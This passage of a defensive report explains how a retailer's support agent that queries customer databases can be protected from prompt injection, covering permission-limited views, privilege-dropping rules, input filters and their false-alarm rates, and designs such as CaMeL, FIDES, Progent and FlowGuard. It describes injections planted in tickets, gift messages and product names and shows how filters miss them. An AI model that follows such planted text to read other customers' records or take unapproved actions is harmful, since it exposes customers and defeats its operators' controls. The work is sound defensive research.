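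The customer's identity must come from the application because anything the model writes may reflect an attacker's text. If the customer number were an ordinary argument in a tool call, an attacker could get the model to enter one customer's number after another. The view would return only one customer's rows each time, but repeated calls could expose the whole table. For the same reason, the database must allow only the application, not the agent, to call the function that accepts the number.

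Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views* lists further restrictions on these queries. They cannot change data or session settings, and they cannot call the same function again, which would let them supply a different identity. With at least one of the methods for running these queries, an administrator can also cap the result's size and number of rows.

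One database account can serve every customer this way, so the retailer does not need 200,000 accounts. Google Cloud contrasts these views with ordinary row-level security, whose rules on a table may not apply to a view of that table without extra configuration. It also says the views help protect against prompt injection, which they do only by limiting the consequences. The model may still follow a planted instruction, but its query will return only one customer's rows.

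This depends on the application having the right number. If a customer logs in before filling in the contact form, the application can take the number from the login. An e-mail is weaker evidence, because a sender can forge the address. The retailer could ask customers who e-mail to log in, or let the agent give them only general information. The model should never work out who the customer is from the text of the ticket.

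A retailer that uses another database can get much the same protection from fixed lookup functions, as long as the application fills in the customer's number. The view gives the model more freedom to sort, count and combine one customer's orders in ways no programmer anticipated.

### When the agent works for someone who can see everything

Carlay advises companies to pass the user's verified identity to the database so that it can apply that person's permissions. This is sound advice where employees have different rights, but it would not limit which records the retailer's ticket agent can open, because the support staff it works for may open any of the 200,000.

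David C cites an "attractively simple" rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A company would not give a stranger access to its privileged tools, so it should not give that access to a model reading the stranger's e-mail.

Under this rule, the retailer's application would open a new session for each ticket and fill in the view with the customer number of whoever wrote the ticket. The employee could still open any record on their own screen, but the agent would see only what that customer could see by logging in to the website.

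*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) generalises the rule. Its software records whose text has influenced the agent and allows an action only if all of those people have permission for it. Reading more text can therefore reduce the agent's authority but never increase it. For example, if an employee is allowed to issue refunds but a customer isn't, the agent can't issue a refund after reading the customer's ticket, even if the employee asks it to.

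They prove that their rule prevents the agent from exceeding anyone's authority, provided the software correctly records the source of every influence on the agent. Staff notes that quote customers would break that condition if the system listed only the employee as the author. The proof covers only actions with outside effects, such as changing a record. Separate rules cover reading and messages, so the proof does not rule out data leaks.

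The order in which an agent reads documents also affects what it can do. In one of their examples, an agent needs two people's documents to carry out two actions, and each person may authorise only one of the actions. The software must refuse both actions if the agent reads both documents first, but the agent can do both if it finishes the first action before opening the second document. This is a reason for the retailer to handle one ticket per session. An agent that has read two customers' tickets would keep only the permissions both customers have. Neither may see the other's orders, so the agent could not look up either customer's orders.

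*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a stricter version, in which software withdraws tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys a planted instruction. Dongol proves, in a proof checked by computer, that if the software removes every tool an injection could call and never gives any back, the real agent leaks nothing that the imaginary one would not.

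If the software withdraws the tools after the agent has opened the e-mail, the model may act before it loses them. Data left in memory from an earlier task can leak in that interval, which is another reason to start each ticket with an empty session.

The proof assumes that a trusted planner fixes the steps before the agent reads any outside content, that each injection triggers a single call, and that the times when the model follows injected instructions are fixed in advance. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call. The retailer's agent chooses its queries after reading the ticket, so the result would apply only if the retailer redesigned the agent around a fixed plan.

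Withdrawing tools also blocks some legitimate work, as Dongol acknowledges. An agent that loses the ability to send messages when it opens an e-mail cannot reply to that e-mail. His criterion does not measure this loss, so an agent that could do nothing would pass. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes systems that return the tools after input from a trusted person or at the start of a fresh session. If the retailer lets an employee's approval restore a tool, the approval should cover one exact message. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the next use of the sending tool, and an injected call uses that approval before the intended reply can.

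Under the less strict rule that David C relays, the retailer's agent could keep drafting replies, but employees would still have to look things up and finish some replies by hand. They would have to do this when a customer asks about a present that a relative ordered from another account, when two neighbours have received each other's parcels, when a complaint calls for a refund that only staff can approve, or when a message comes from an unverified sender and the agent therefore has no right to open any record.

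Neither Dongol nor Buckley and Schroeder de Witt measured how often such cases arise, and the frequency will differ between companies. The retailer could estimate its own by counting how many replies in a month of closed tickets relied on another customer's record or on an action that the customer could not have taken alone. If the share is small, the rule will cause little disruption. If it is large, sending those tickets to staff would be safer than widening the agent's access for everyone.

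### Counting the records within reach

The retailer calculates the records within reach by assuming that an attacker controls every query during the session, then counting the customers for whom the database would return at least one row. The model's instructions and usual behaviour do not affect the count.

| Arrangement | Rule in the database | Records within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | The account can read the whole customer table | 200,000 |
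| Work queue | The account can read customers with a ticket in the current queue | 40 |
| Per-customer view | The account can read only the view, and the application supplies one customer's number | 1 |

The middle row assumes a queue of 40 tickets from 40 different customers. Row-level security can enforce this limit by checking each customer row against the list of tickets assigned to the agent. This cuts the number of customers whose rows the agent can read by a factor of 5,000 and lets it compare related tickets, such as when a courier has lost a van of parcels. It is a reasonable compromise for a retailer that needs such comparisons.

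The figure of 40 holds only if the queue stays the same throughout the session. If the application refills it three times with new customers' tickets, the count rises to 160. The agent must not be able to add tickets to its own queue, since each one would give it access to another record. The application should also verify the sender before linking a ticket to a customer's account, or an outsider could give the agent access to another customer's record by writing in that customer's name.

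Even with the per-customer view, the one record the agent can read may belong to someone other than the attacker. An attacker can send a present with a gift message, which is stored with the recipient's order. If the recipient later contacts support, the agent may read the message while it has access to the recipient's record. The easiest remedy is to leave the gift message out of the view, because the agent doesn't need it to find a parcel.

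The count gives every record equal weight and covers only the tables the retailer remembered to include. One row containing a password for another system could expose far more than one customer. Copies of customer data in search indexes, old exports or reporting tables also belong in the count if the agent's account can read them.

The retailer can check its figure by logging in with the agent's own account. Google Cloud ends its instructions with a similar test, in which the limited account tries to read the underlying table and gets a "permission denied" error. The retailer should try to read every table, then count the customers it can see through each view. It should repeat the test whenever someone adds a table, changes a view or gives the agent a new tool, since any of these can raise the number of customers the agent can see from one back to 200,000.

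## Filtering records before the model reads them

An input filter is software that detects, marks or removes suspected instructions before the model reads a text. It is meant to make the agent harder to mislead, while database permissions limit what a misled agent can read. At the retailer, the filter would process records from the database before they enter the prompt. The four main kinds of filter would treat a complaint about a late parcel differently.

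| Filter | How it works | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Scores the text for its resemblance to an injection | The whole ticket or none of it |
| Marking | Adds symbols to the text or encodes it | The whole ticket, labelled as data |
| Sanitiser | Deletes passages that look like instructions to an AI | The ticket, possibly with gaps |
| Typed fields | Keep only values in a fixed format | An order number, a date and a type of problem |

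Classifiers, marking and model-based sanitisers are probabilistic defences in Microsoft's (2025) terms, because they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Typed fields can be a deterministic defence if ordinary software checks them.

### Classifiers

A classifier is usually a small model that gives each text a score. The retailer chooses a threshold, and its software drops or holds any text that scores above it. This is the easiest defence to install because the agent and its model stay the same.

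*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen classifiers on the kind of text an agent's tools return. Some of it came from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the correct database lookups for 675 tasks without any model, which produced 1,533 harmless results. He created malicious results by adding known attack instructions to product names, which an outside seller could write on a real marketplace.

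At their default settings, some classifiers flagged none of the harmless results, while one flagged 93%. A popular classifier from ProtectAI flagged 67%, but only 1.2% of ordinary business e-mails. In a separate set of banking tasks, another classifier, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change.

Liu then set each threshold so that 1% of harmless results would trigger a false alarm. Detection on τ-bench ranged from 3% to 100%. A high score on one benchmark did not reliably predict a high score on another. PIGuard caught 95% of injections in a benchmark of e-mails, tables and code, but only 2% in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. PIGuard's training data included many texts from the first benchmark. The best classifier on both agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on inputs that resembled tool results.

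False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, and a company can measure them without any attacks, so the retailer should test each candidate on the retailer's own past query results before buying. It should also test different record formats, because removing the field names cut PIGuard's false alarms on one set from 20% to 6.7%. PIGuard still missed nearly all the injections, however, when Liu set the threshold for 1% false alarms.

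A list of forbidden phrases is a cruder version of the same idea. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) included a rule-based detector for comparison, which caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the harmless texts chosen because they resembled attacks.

### Marking and what followed it

Marking leaves the whole ticket in the prompt but changes how it looks, so that the model can distinguish data from instructions. Microsoft researchers introduced the best-known version in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They tried putting symbols before and after the outside text, inserting a special character throughout it, and encoding it in a format such as base-64, which turns it into letters, digits and symbols. In each case, they used the developer's instructions to tell the model not to obey the marked text.

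*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) summarises early results in which attack success fell from over 50% to under 2%. Later tests of the simplest version, with symbols at each end, found much smaller reductions. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested it on three openly available models under the strongest of three standard attacks. The success rate fell from 26% to 23% on one model, 30% to 25% on another, and 22% to 13% on the third.

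*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google tested its Gemini models on e-mails with a marker inserted every eight characters. The marking worked mainly by disrupting how the model split planted text into tokens, which suggests that it would not work on every kind of text. Dongol has since proved that, for any reversible marking, there could be a model that reacts to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the original, so any guarantee depends on an assumption about the model.

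Microsoft still offers marking as an option, switched off by default, that encodes documents in base-64. The encoding adds tokens, which can raise the cost and may push a large document over the model's input limit. References to the encoding also occasionally appear in the model's answers, which would confuse customers.

Researchers have since moved from asking a model to respect a boundary to training it to do so. StruQ and SecAlign retrain the model. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and adds four special markers to show where the trusted instructions and the outside data each start and end. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent those markers.

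On one small Llama model, the markers cut attack success from 55% to zero in one benchmark and from 74% to 2% in another. With a simpler form of training on a similar model, attacks succeeded 23% of the time when all four markers were at the front of the prompt, but 0.5% of the time when they were at the boundaries. The markers remained effective against test attacks designed with full knowledge of them, although the training had included attacks of the same type.

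All four models in the study were small, and the tests measured written answers rather than database queries. In one benchmark, attacks still succeeded against one model 13% of the time. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a retailer that rents a closed model could use it only if the model provider adopted it.

### Sanitisers and the design of CommandSans

A sanitiser deletes suspicious passages and lets the rest of the text through. CommandSans, which Das and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the security company Snyk published in October 2025, removes every instruction addressed to an AI without classifying it as malicious or harmless. The principle is that data should not contain executable instructions.

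Das and colleagues took 4,000 harmless examples from two public collections and had GPT-4 tag instructions to an AI, but not requests to a human reader. They then trained a small model to label each token as part of an AI instruction or not, and ordinary software deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. They deliberately chose a model that cannot follow instructions, because an attacker can mislead a general-purpose model used as a sanitiser, as they found with their own GPT-4 tagger. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes that riskier design, in which a language model reads the user's task and a tool result and removes any injection it finds.

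A second version, CommandSans\*, was also trained on about 5,400 synthetic tool results containing attacks. The table gives its results on AgentDojo. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7%, 3.5% | 69%, 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0%, 0.7% | 89%, 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0%, 0.8% | 79%, 74% |

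Stopping the agent whenever a classifier flagged a suspected attack reduced attack success to zero, but GPT-4o then completed only 7% of the tasks. This comparison probably makes CommandSans look better than it should, because the classifier appears to be the Sentinel model that flagged under 1% of harmless AgentDojo results in Liu's test. The way Das and colleagues set it up may explain much of the low completion rate.

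The extra training did not help everywhere. In BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in e-mails, tables and other documents, the first version cut attack success from 57% to 14%, but CommandSans\* cut it only to 27%. On tables, the closest match to database rows, attack success was 11% with the first version and 45% with CommandSans\*. Neither version helped much on questions about code.

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an e-mail agent. The experts had the source code and could see which passages the filter removed. About 34% of their attacks worked without the filter and 2.8% with it. CommandSans\* lowered the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers trained it after these attacks, so the experts could not adapt to it.

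These tests do not cover a problem that arises at support desks. The designers assumed that a trusted user gives the agent its task and that outside text is only data, but a customer's ticket is outside text that also contains a task. A customer who knows that software reads the tickets may address the AI directly and write "please check whether my refund has gone through". A sanitiser working as designed would delete that request.

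*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes whole sentences rather than smaller pieces of text. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model. One rule replaces any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, which might be sensible in an accounts department but would also remove an honest customer's new bank details for a refund.

### Typed fields

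Typed fields replace free text with values in a fixed format, such as a date, an order number or one of ten types of problem. The retailer already has some, including the date column in its order table. That column cannot hold a sentence, so ordinary software can pass its contents to the model without checking them for instructions. Where a contact form offers a menu, the application should accept only the listed choices.

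Yu and colleagues apply the idea to tools that return more than the agent needs. Before each call, the model describes the data it expects, including its format and any limits on its values. A model then extracts only that data from the result. For long texts, a second step shows the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If so, the model removes the passage responsible.

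Under the strongest attack, the two steps together cut the attack's success rate on one model from 30% to 0.1%. They also cut the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack from 84% to 45%. With extraction alone, that share was 64%. Much of this loss came from mistakes the models made when extracting or deleting text. The retailer can avoid these mistakes for columns that already have a type.

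The second step would work badly for the retailer, because an ordinary question about a late parcel is supposed to make the agent look up an order. A test that treats every tool call as suspicious would flag a large share of legitimate tickets.

A typed field also accepts a false value in the right format. Yu and colleagues give the example of a planted e-mail address that diverts a payment. If someone entered another customer's order number in the retailer's form, the field would accept it, but the per-customer view would not return the order. Typed fields therefore need to be used together with access permissions.

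### When a record is written, when it is read, or both

Filtering a record when someone writes it means the software checks each text only once, and the form can prompt the customer to correct an entry while they are still on the page. This is the natural stage for typed fields and a good time to record who supplied each text, which is hard to establish after staff have copied it elsewhere.

A check at this stage misses text that entered by another route, such as an import from an old system. It also catches only what the filter could detect at the time. Microsoft continually updates its classifier, Prompt Shields, to cover new attack techniques, but an update does not affect tickets that an earlier version passed.

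Filtering records as the agent reads them covers old records and uses the latest version of the filter, though it adds a short delay to every lookup. The classifiers in Liu's study work this way, screening each tool result before it enters the prompt. The retailer could also scan its stored text before connecting the agent. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a scan of 200,000 harmless customer records would produce about 2,000 false alarms. Keeping old free text out of the agent's view may cost the retailer less, especially if replies rarely depend on it.

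Two pieces of text, such as a subject line and a message or notes from two different months, may each look harmless but read as an instruction when the software places them together. A filter that checks each field separately on arrival will miss that instruction. The reading-time filter should therefore check the assembled text, in the order the model will receive it. The retailer should also confirm that the filter processes long inputs to the end, because many of the classifiers Liu tested truncated them.

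The tests by Liu and by Das and colleagues used complete injections, so their detection rates don't show how well filters catch injections split into parts. Starting each ticket with an empty session and showing the model fewer fields would leave it less text to combine.

The retailer should filter at both points, using typed fields and source labels when a record is written and a classifier or sanitiser when it is read. The second filter should work on a copy, because staff will need the customer's original words if there is a dispute, and investigators will need them after an attack.

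### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 tickets a day during a sale, one of them malicious. Its classifier detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets. On average, it would flag about 100 honest tickets a day and miss one attack every 20 days.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tickets | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Honest tickets | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |

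About 0.9% of flagged tickets would be malicious (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99)). Staff would see about 100 false alarms and roughly one real attack a day. Over twenty such days, the classifier would miss one attack.

Even if the classifier caught every attack, the share of flagged tickets that were malicious would still be just under 1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.01%, before half the flagged tickets were malicious.

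Shire and Kim found the same effect with real classifiers. Their best classifier's alarms were correct 89% of the time when one text in ten was an attack, but only 7% of the time when one in a thousand was.

The retailer could have even more false alarms, since the agent reads several texts for each ticket. If it reads five and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 4.9% of honest tickets will trigger at least one, or 490 tickets a day.

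False alarms also affect some customers more than others. Shire and Kim's best classifier did almost perfectly on their main test, but it flagged 31% of harmless, security-related texts from public collections. They chose those texts to be difficult, so the rate doesn't predict how often the classifier would flag messages in a support queue. But a customer who pastes a scam e-mail sent in the retailer's name into a ticket to report it is submitting this kind of text. Extra training almost eliminated false alarms on harmless examples written for the benchmark, but left the rate on the public texts at 31%.

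### What blocking, quarantining and stripping do to honest customers

If the software blocks flagged tickets, about 100 honest people a day get no answer. Some will resend the same message, and the classifier will probably block it again. A customer trying to report fraud might reasonably conclude that the retailer doesn't care. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, lower trust in the safeguard and extra costs among the effects of false alarms.

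Quarantining a ticket sends it to a person. At five minutes each, 101 tickets would take more than eight hours, about one employee's working day. The customers wait longer but get an answer. Staff should write these replies themselves instead of deciding whether to release each ticket to the agent, because after a hundred false alarms an employee may well approve the one real attack out of habit.

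Stripping is the fastest option because the agent replies to what remains of the ticket, but it may confidently answer the wrong question. For example, if the sanitiser removes a scam e-mail pasted into the ticket, the agent may thank the customer for getting in touch and ask what the problem is. Staff who review the draft should therefore see the original ticket with the deleted passages highlighted.

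For the retailer, quarantining is the best default at 100 false alarms a day. At 490 a day, quarantining would need about five people, so stripping the suspect text and highlighting it in the original looks better. Blocking makes sense only when no customer is waiting, such as when the agent is summarising product reviews.

### The case for an imperfect filter

The main objection is that phrase lists and classifiers fail against attackers who adapt to them. Liu accepts this and describes his detection rates as upper bounds.

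A filter can reduce the number of injection attempts that reach stronger controls. Khodayari and colleagues found that many attempts on the web are copies of a few templates. A filter can easily remove such copies. Microsoft uses filters for this purpose, but designs its systems so that an injection that gets through should not harm customers.

Filters also help keep the agent on the user's task. As *SPILLWAY* points out, a stronger control can stop a harmful action, but a model that has read an injection may still ignore what the user asked for. For example, if the agent read a planted gift message, the recipient could get a useless or misleading reply even though the per-customer view protected everyone else's records. Removing the planted text before the agent reads it would prevent this.

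A filter does not reduce the number of records within reach, so the retailer should not relax its permissions after installing one.

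## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions about queries

Besides limiting permissions and filtering text, a designer can build the agent so that the model chooses which query to run without seeing outsiders' text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs and applies them to ten kinds of agent. The designs are based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

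They think a general-purpose agent probably can't offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences depend on today's kind of language model. Their patterns therefore restrict what an agent can do, and the retailer has to find out how much of its support work the agent could still do under those restrictions.

### Four designs for an agent that writes SQL

One of the ten agents answers questions about a company's databases, such as how salaries are distributed in a department. It writes and runs a SQL query, and may write a Python program to analyse or chart the results. If the answer looks incomplete, it writes another query. An attacker may control the question or the contents of the database.

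| Design | What the company gains | What it loses or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Staff get answers without knowing SQL or Python | Planted text can make the agent copy, change or delete data, or run harmful code |
| Plan fixed before the data arrive | Text in the database cannot influence any model | The agent cannot study the results and decide to ask for more |
| Sandboxed code | Harmful code cannot reach other systems, and the agent keeps all its functions | Confidential data can still leak through the analysis or a chart |
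| Approval or guardrails | A person or a classifier checks each transfer of data | People face too many requests, and classifiers make mistakes |

When the plan comes first, the model writes the query and the analysis program from the question alone. Ordinary software runs both, and no model reads the results. Suppose the retailer's analyst asks which courier had the most late parcels last month. The model writes a query that groups orders by courier and a program that draws a chart. A planted instruction in a delivery note can't affect either, because the model has finished its work before the database returns any rows. But if half the orders have no courier recorded, the model can't detect this, so the analyst has to spot the gap in the chart and ask again.

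The sandbox and the guardrails work better as additions to this design than as replacements for it. A sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections a program needs, limits the harm from bad code. A malicious question could still lead the model to write such code, even if the database contents could not. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see less need to sandbox the SQL, since the database has its own access rights. They consider it impractical for users to approve every transfer, because the number of approval requests grows with each question and retry.

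A fixed plan does not protect against a malicious question. That is acceptable for the analyst, who works for the retailer. The support agent is a harder case because a customer's ticket is both the request and the untrusted text.

### Choosing from a list

In the action-selector pattern, the model can respond to an untrusted request only by picking from a list of actions that a programmer wrote in advance. Ordinary software carries out the action and sends the result to the user without showing it to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this pattern to a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot, which compares each message with an allowlist of requests that an honest customer might make. The chatbot turns away a customer whose reasonable request resembles nothing on the allowlist.

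The retailer's list might have ten items, such as "send order status" and "pass to staff". A model reads the ticket about the missing parcel and picks "send order status". The application looks up the latest order through the per-customer view and puts the delivery date into a standard letter. A planted instruction could make the model pick the wrong item, and the customer would then get the wrong letter, but it could not add or change a query.

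The protection then depends on what is on the list. If one item cancels an order, a customer who pastes a scam e-mail into a ticket could accidentally cancel an order. The retailer should leave such items out, or have the application ask the logged-in customer to confirm.

Standard letters also answer some complaints badly. The retailer could instead have a model write the letter after the lookup, with the ticket removed from its prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this context minimisation. The model would see only the chosen item and the order details, so the ticket could not influence the letter's wording, but the letter also could not respond to anything specific the customer had written.

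Another of the patterns, map-reduce, works well for studying old complaints. An isolated model reads each ticket separately and can return only a category, and an ordinary program counts the categories. A malicious ticket can cause the model to misclassify it but can't affect how the program counts the others.

### One model to plan and another to read

Some tickets need a proper reading and a specific reply. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing this work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, stores the quarantined model's output under a variable name. The privileged model can use that name to specify where the output should go without receiving the output itself.

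Suppose an employee asks for a draft reply to ticket 4817. The privileged model receives only that request. It instructs the orchestrator to fetch the ticket and the customer's latest order, give both to the quarantined model, and save the output as a draft. The quarantined model may well follow an instruction planted in the ticket, but it can only write text. It has no connection to the database, so it can't fetch another customer's order.

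CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, turns the privileged model's plan into a computer program. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after what he called two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution. For the retailer's ticket, a program of this kind might look like this:

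```python
ticket = get_ticket(4817)
order = get_latest_order(ticket.customer_number)
reply = reader("Answer the customer", ticket.message, order)
save_draft(ticket.customer_number, reply)
```

The privileged model writes the program from the employee's request before any software opens the ticket. The `reader` function passes material to the quarantined model. An interpreter runs the program line by line. It accepts only a stripped-down form of Python and records where each value came from, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

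When the program fetches the ticket, the interpreter labels the message as untrusted. It labels the customer number as trusted because the application took it from the login. The order lookup uses only that number. The quarantined model reads the message before writing the reply, so the reply is also labelled untrusted. Before the program saves the reply as a draft, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule for the tool that saves drafts. The rule might allow untrusted text in the body but require a trusted recipient. If the recipient's number had come from the message instead, the interpreter could block the call or ask the employee to confirm it.

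The program is complete before a planted instruction arrives, so the instruction can't add a line to it. An attacker could still choose a value that a permitted line uses, and the label check guards against this.

The retailer may not need the privileged model for routine tickets. The request is the same each time, so a programmer could write these four lines once and have a colleague review them. A model that writes a new program for each request is more useful when employees make varied requests, such as asking for every open complaint about one courier.

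Any such plan can fail because its author doesn't know what the data will contain. Fetching the latest order helps with a question about a late parcel, but not with one about last year's invoice. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine defences on AgentDyn, a set of tasks in which an agent finds necessary information as it works. CaMeL was among the defences that stopped most attacks but let the agent complete relatively few tasks.

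### Labels for who wrote a text and who may read it

CaMeL's checks are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and uses those labels to decide which actions to block. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in general how such labels work in agents and describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft.

An integrity label lists everyone who could have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it. When software combines two pieces, it merges the lists of writers but keeps only the readers who appear on both lists. Suppose only customer A and the support staff may read order A, and only customer B and the support staff may read order B. Only the staff may read a text based on both orders, so the software would refuse to send it to customer A, even if a planted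 instruction had caused the orders to be combined.

FIDES applies two main rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read everything that went into it.

Under these rules, once a simple agent reads one customer's message, the whole conversation counts as untrusted and every later payment fails. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted values in variables, as Willison proposed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names FIDES and CaMeL as implementations of that pattern. FIDES hides a value only if showing it would change the conversation's label. The planning model could therefore see an order's status and delivery date but would get a placeholder for the gift message.

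The planning model can also send an isolated model a question about hidden text and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from ten categories at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). Neither can hold a planted instruction, so a rule may let the planning model receive the answer and keep access to its tools. The retailer could solve the invoice problem by having the isolated model sort the ticket into one of ten categories, after which the planning model would choose the matching lookup.

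A short answer can still be harmful. If one of the ten categories leads to a refund, an attacker only needs to get the ticket into that category. The restriction stops outsiders from adding options, but the retailer still has to make sure every option is safe if an outsider chooses it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that had no variables. With the rules switched off, they counted 152 successful injections against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, they counted none against either, after excluding cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

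| Type of task | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Its average completion rate across the four types is 50%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic agent under those rules doubled to 16 points. Today's models would probably do better.

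A better model won't recover all of the loss, because FIDES blocked some tasks by design. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but FIDES blocked the payment once the agent had read the file. A support ticket is the same sort of document, so the banking results are probably a better guide for the retailer than the office ones. Typed answers might help with such tasks, but the version Costa and colleagues tested did not strictly enforce them.

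The labels in the test were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The retailer doesn't know where an attack will come from, so it has to base its labels on its own inventory, and any field missing from that inventory would be mislabelled.

Even with correct labels, the guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about the data. For example, if the retailer automatically told a customer that their ticket had gone to the fraud team, the customer would learn something about their record without seeing it.

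### Rules that can shrink without approval but not grow

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a check between the agent and its tools. The check applies a set of rules, each of which names a tool and the values it may receive. For a ticket from customer 1042, the rules might allow an order lookup for that customer number and a draft addressed to that customer. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

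A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before it sees any outside text. It may propose changes as the agent gathers information, and a planted instruction could mislead it at that stage. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to check whether each proposal would allow any call that the old rules blocked. If it would, the change needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. Otherwise, Progent adopts it automatically.

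Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every request for wider access, as a careless user might. The initial rules alone cut attack success to 2.5%. Only 6% of the proposed rule changes asked for wider access, so a person could review those requests without much work, and no attack succeeded when someone did.

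In that test, Shi and colleagues always allowed tools that only read non-sensitive data, since agents need them to plan. The same setting would be dangerous for the retailer, because a customer lookup also only reads data but can still disclose records. The retailer should therefore write a rule for every query on customer data.

Progent can handle a task that changes halfway through if someone approves the wider access, but *Environment Steering* found that Progent too completed relatively few AgentDyn tasks. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only permitted calls or affect only what the agent writes.

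### Putting the rule in the database

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent each protect only the agents that run inside them. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) argue in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, a Columbia University paper for the CIDR 2026 database conference, that the database itself should control the flow of data. Companies once left access control to each application and later moved it into the database, and the paper proposes the same move for what it calls Data Flow Control. Row-level security decides which rows a query may read, whereas a data flow policy can also depend on how the query combines those rows.

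The method relies on provenance, the record of which input rows produced each row of a result. Suppose a query joins the customer table to the order table and counts each customer's orders. One customer, in row c, has placed two orders, in rows o₁ and o₂. The provenance of that customer's count is:

c × o₁ + c × o₂

A multiplication sign shows that the database joined two rows, so it needed both. A plus sign shows that several combinations contributed to one result, here because the query counted them together. The database might group the orders before joining them, which gives c × (o₁ + o₂). The query returns the same count, but a policy based on the number of row symbols would count three here and four in the expanded form. Summers and colleagues define their policies on the expanded form, so that a policy's result doesn't depend on how the database runs the query.

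They write the policies in a language called FlowGuard. The one against prompt injection, applied to the retailer's tickets, is three lines long:

```
POLICY OVER tickets
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

Every ticket has a boolean flag called `sanitized`. The flag starts as false on anything a user or an agent writes, and becomes true once the text passes a check. The policy applies to any query that uses the ticket table. For each result row, `bool_and` tests whether the flag is true for all the contributing tickets, and the database drops the row if it is not.

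The policy is deliberately cautious. If the analyst counts tickets by courier and just one of a courier's 500 tickets is unchecked, the result omits that courier, even though a number can't carry an instruction. The mark also applies to a whole row, so an unchecked gift message in the order table would hide the delivery date stored beside it.

Recording full provenance can slow a query more than 10,000 times, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). FlowGuard avoids recording it by adding the test to the query. The analyst's count would become something like this:

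```sql
SELECT courier, COUNT(*)
FROM tickets
GROUP BY courier
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

The model writes the first three lines and FlowGuard adds the last, which keeps only the couriers whose tickets all have a true mark.

Summers and colleagues measured how much time FlowGuard added to some of the queries in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark of business queries. It added almost no time to most of them, and a few ran faster than without a policy. FlowGuard added at most a tenth of the time that two systems that record provenance did. The test policy dropped results based on fewer than 1,500 rows, so the experiment did not measure resistance to attack.

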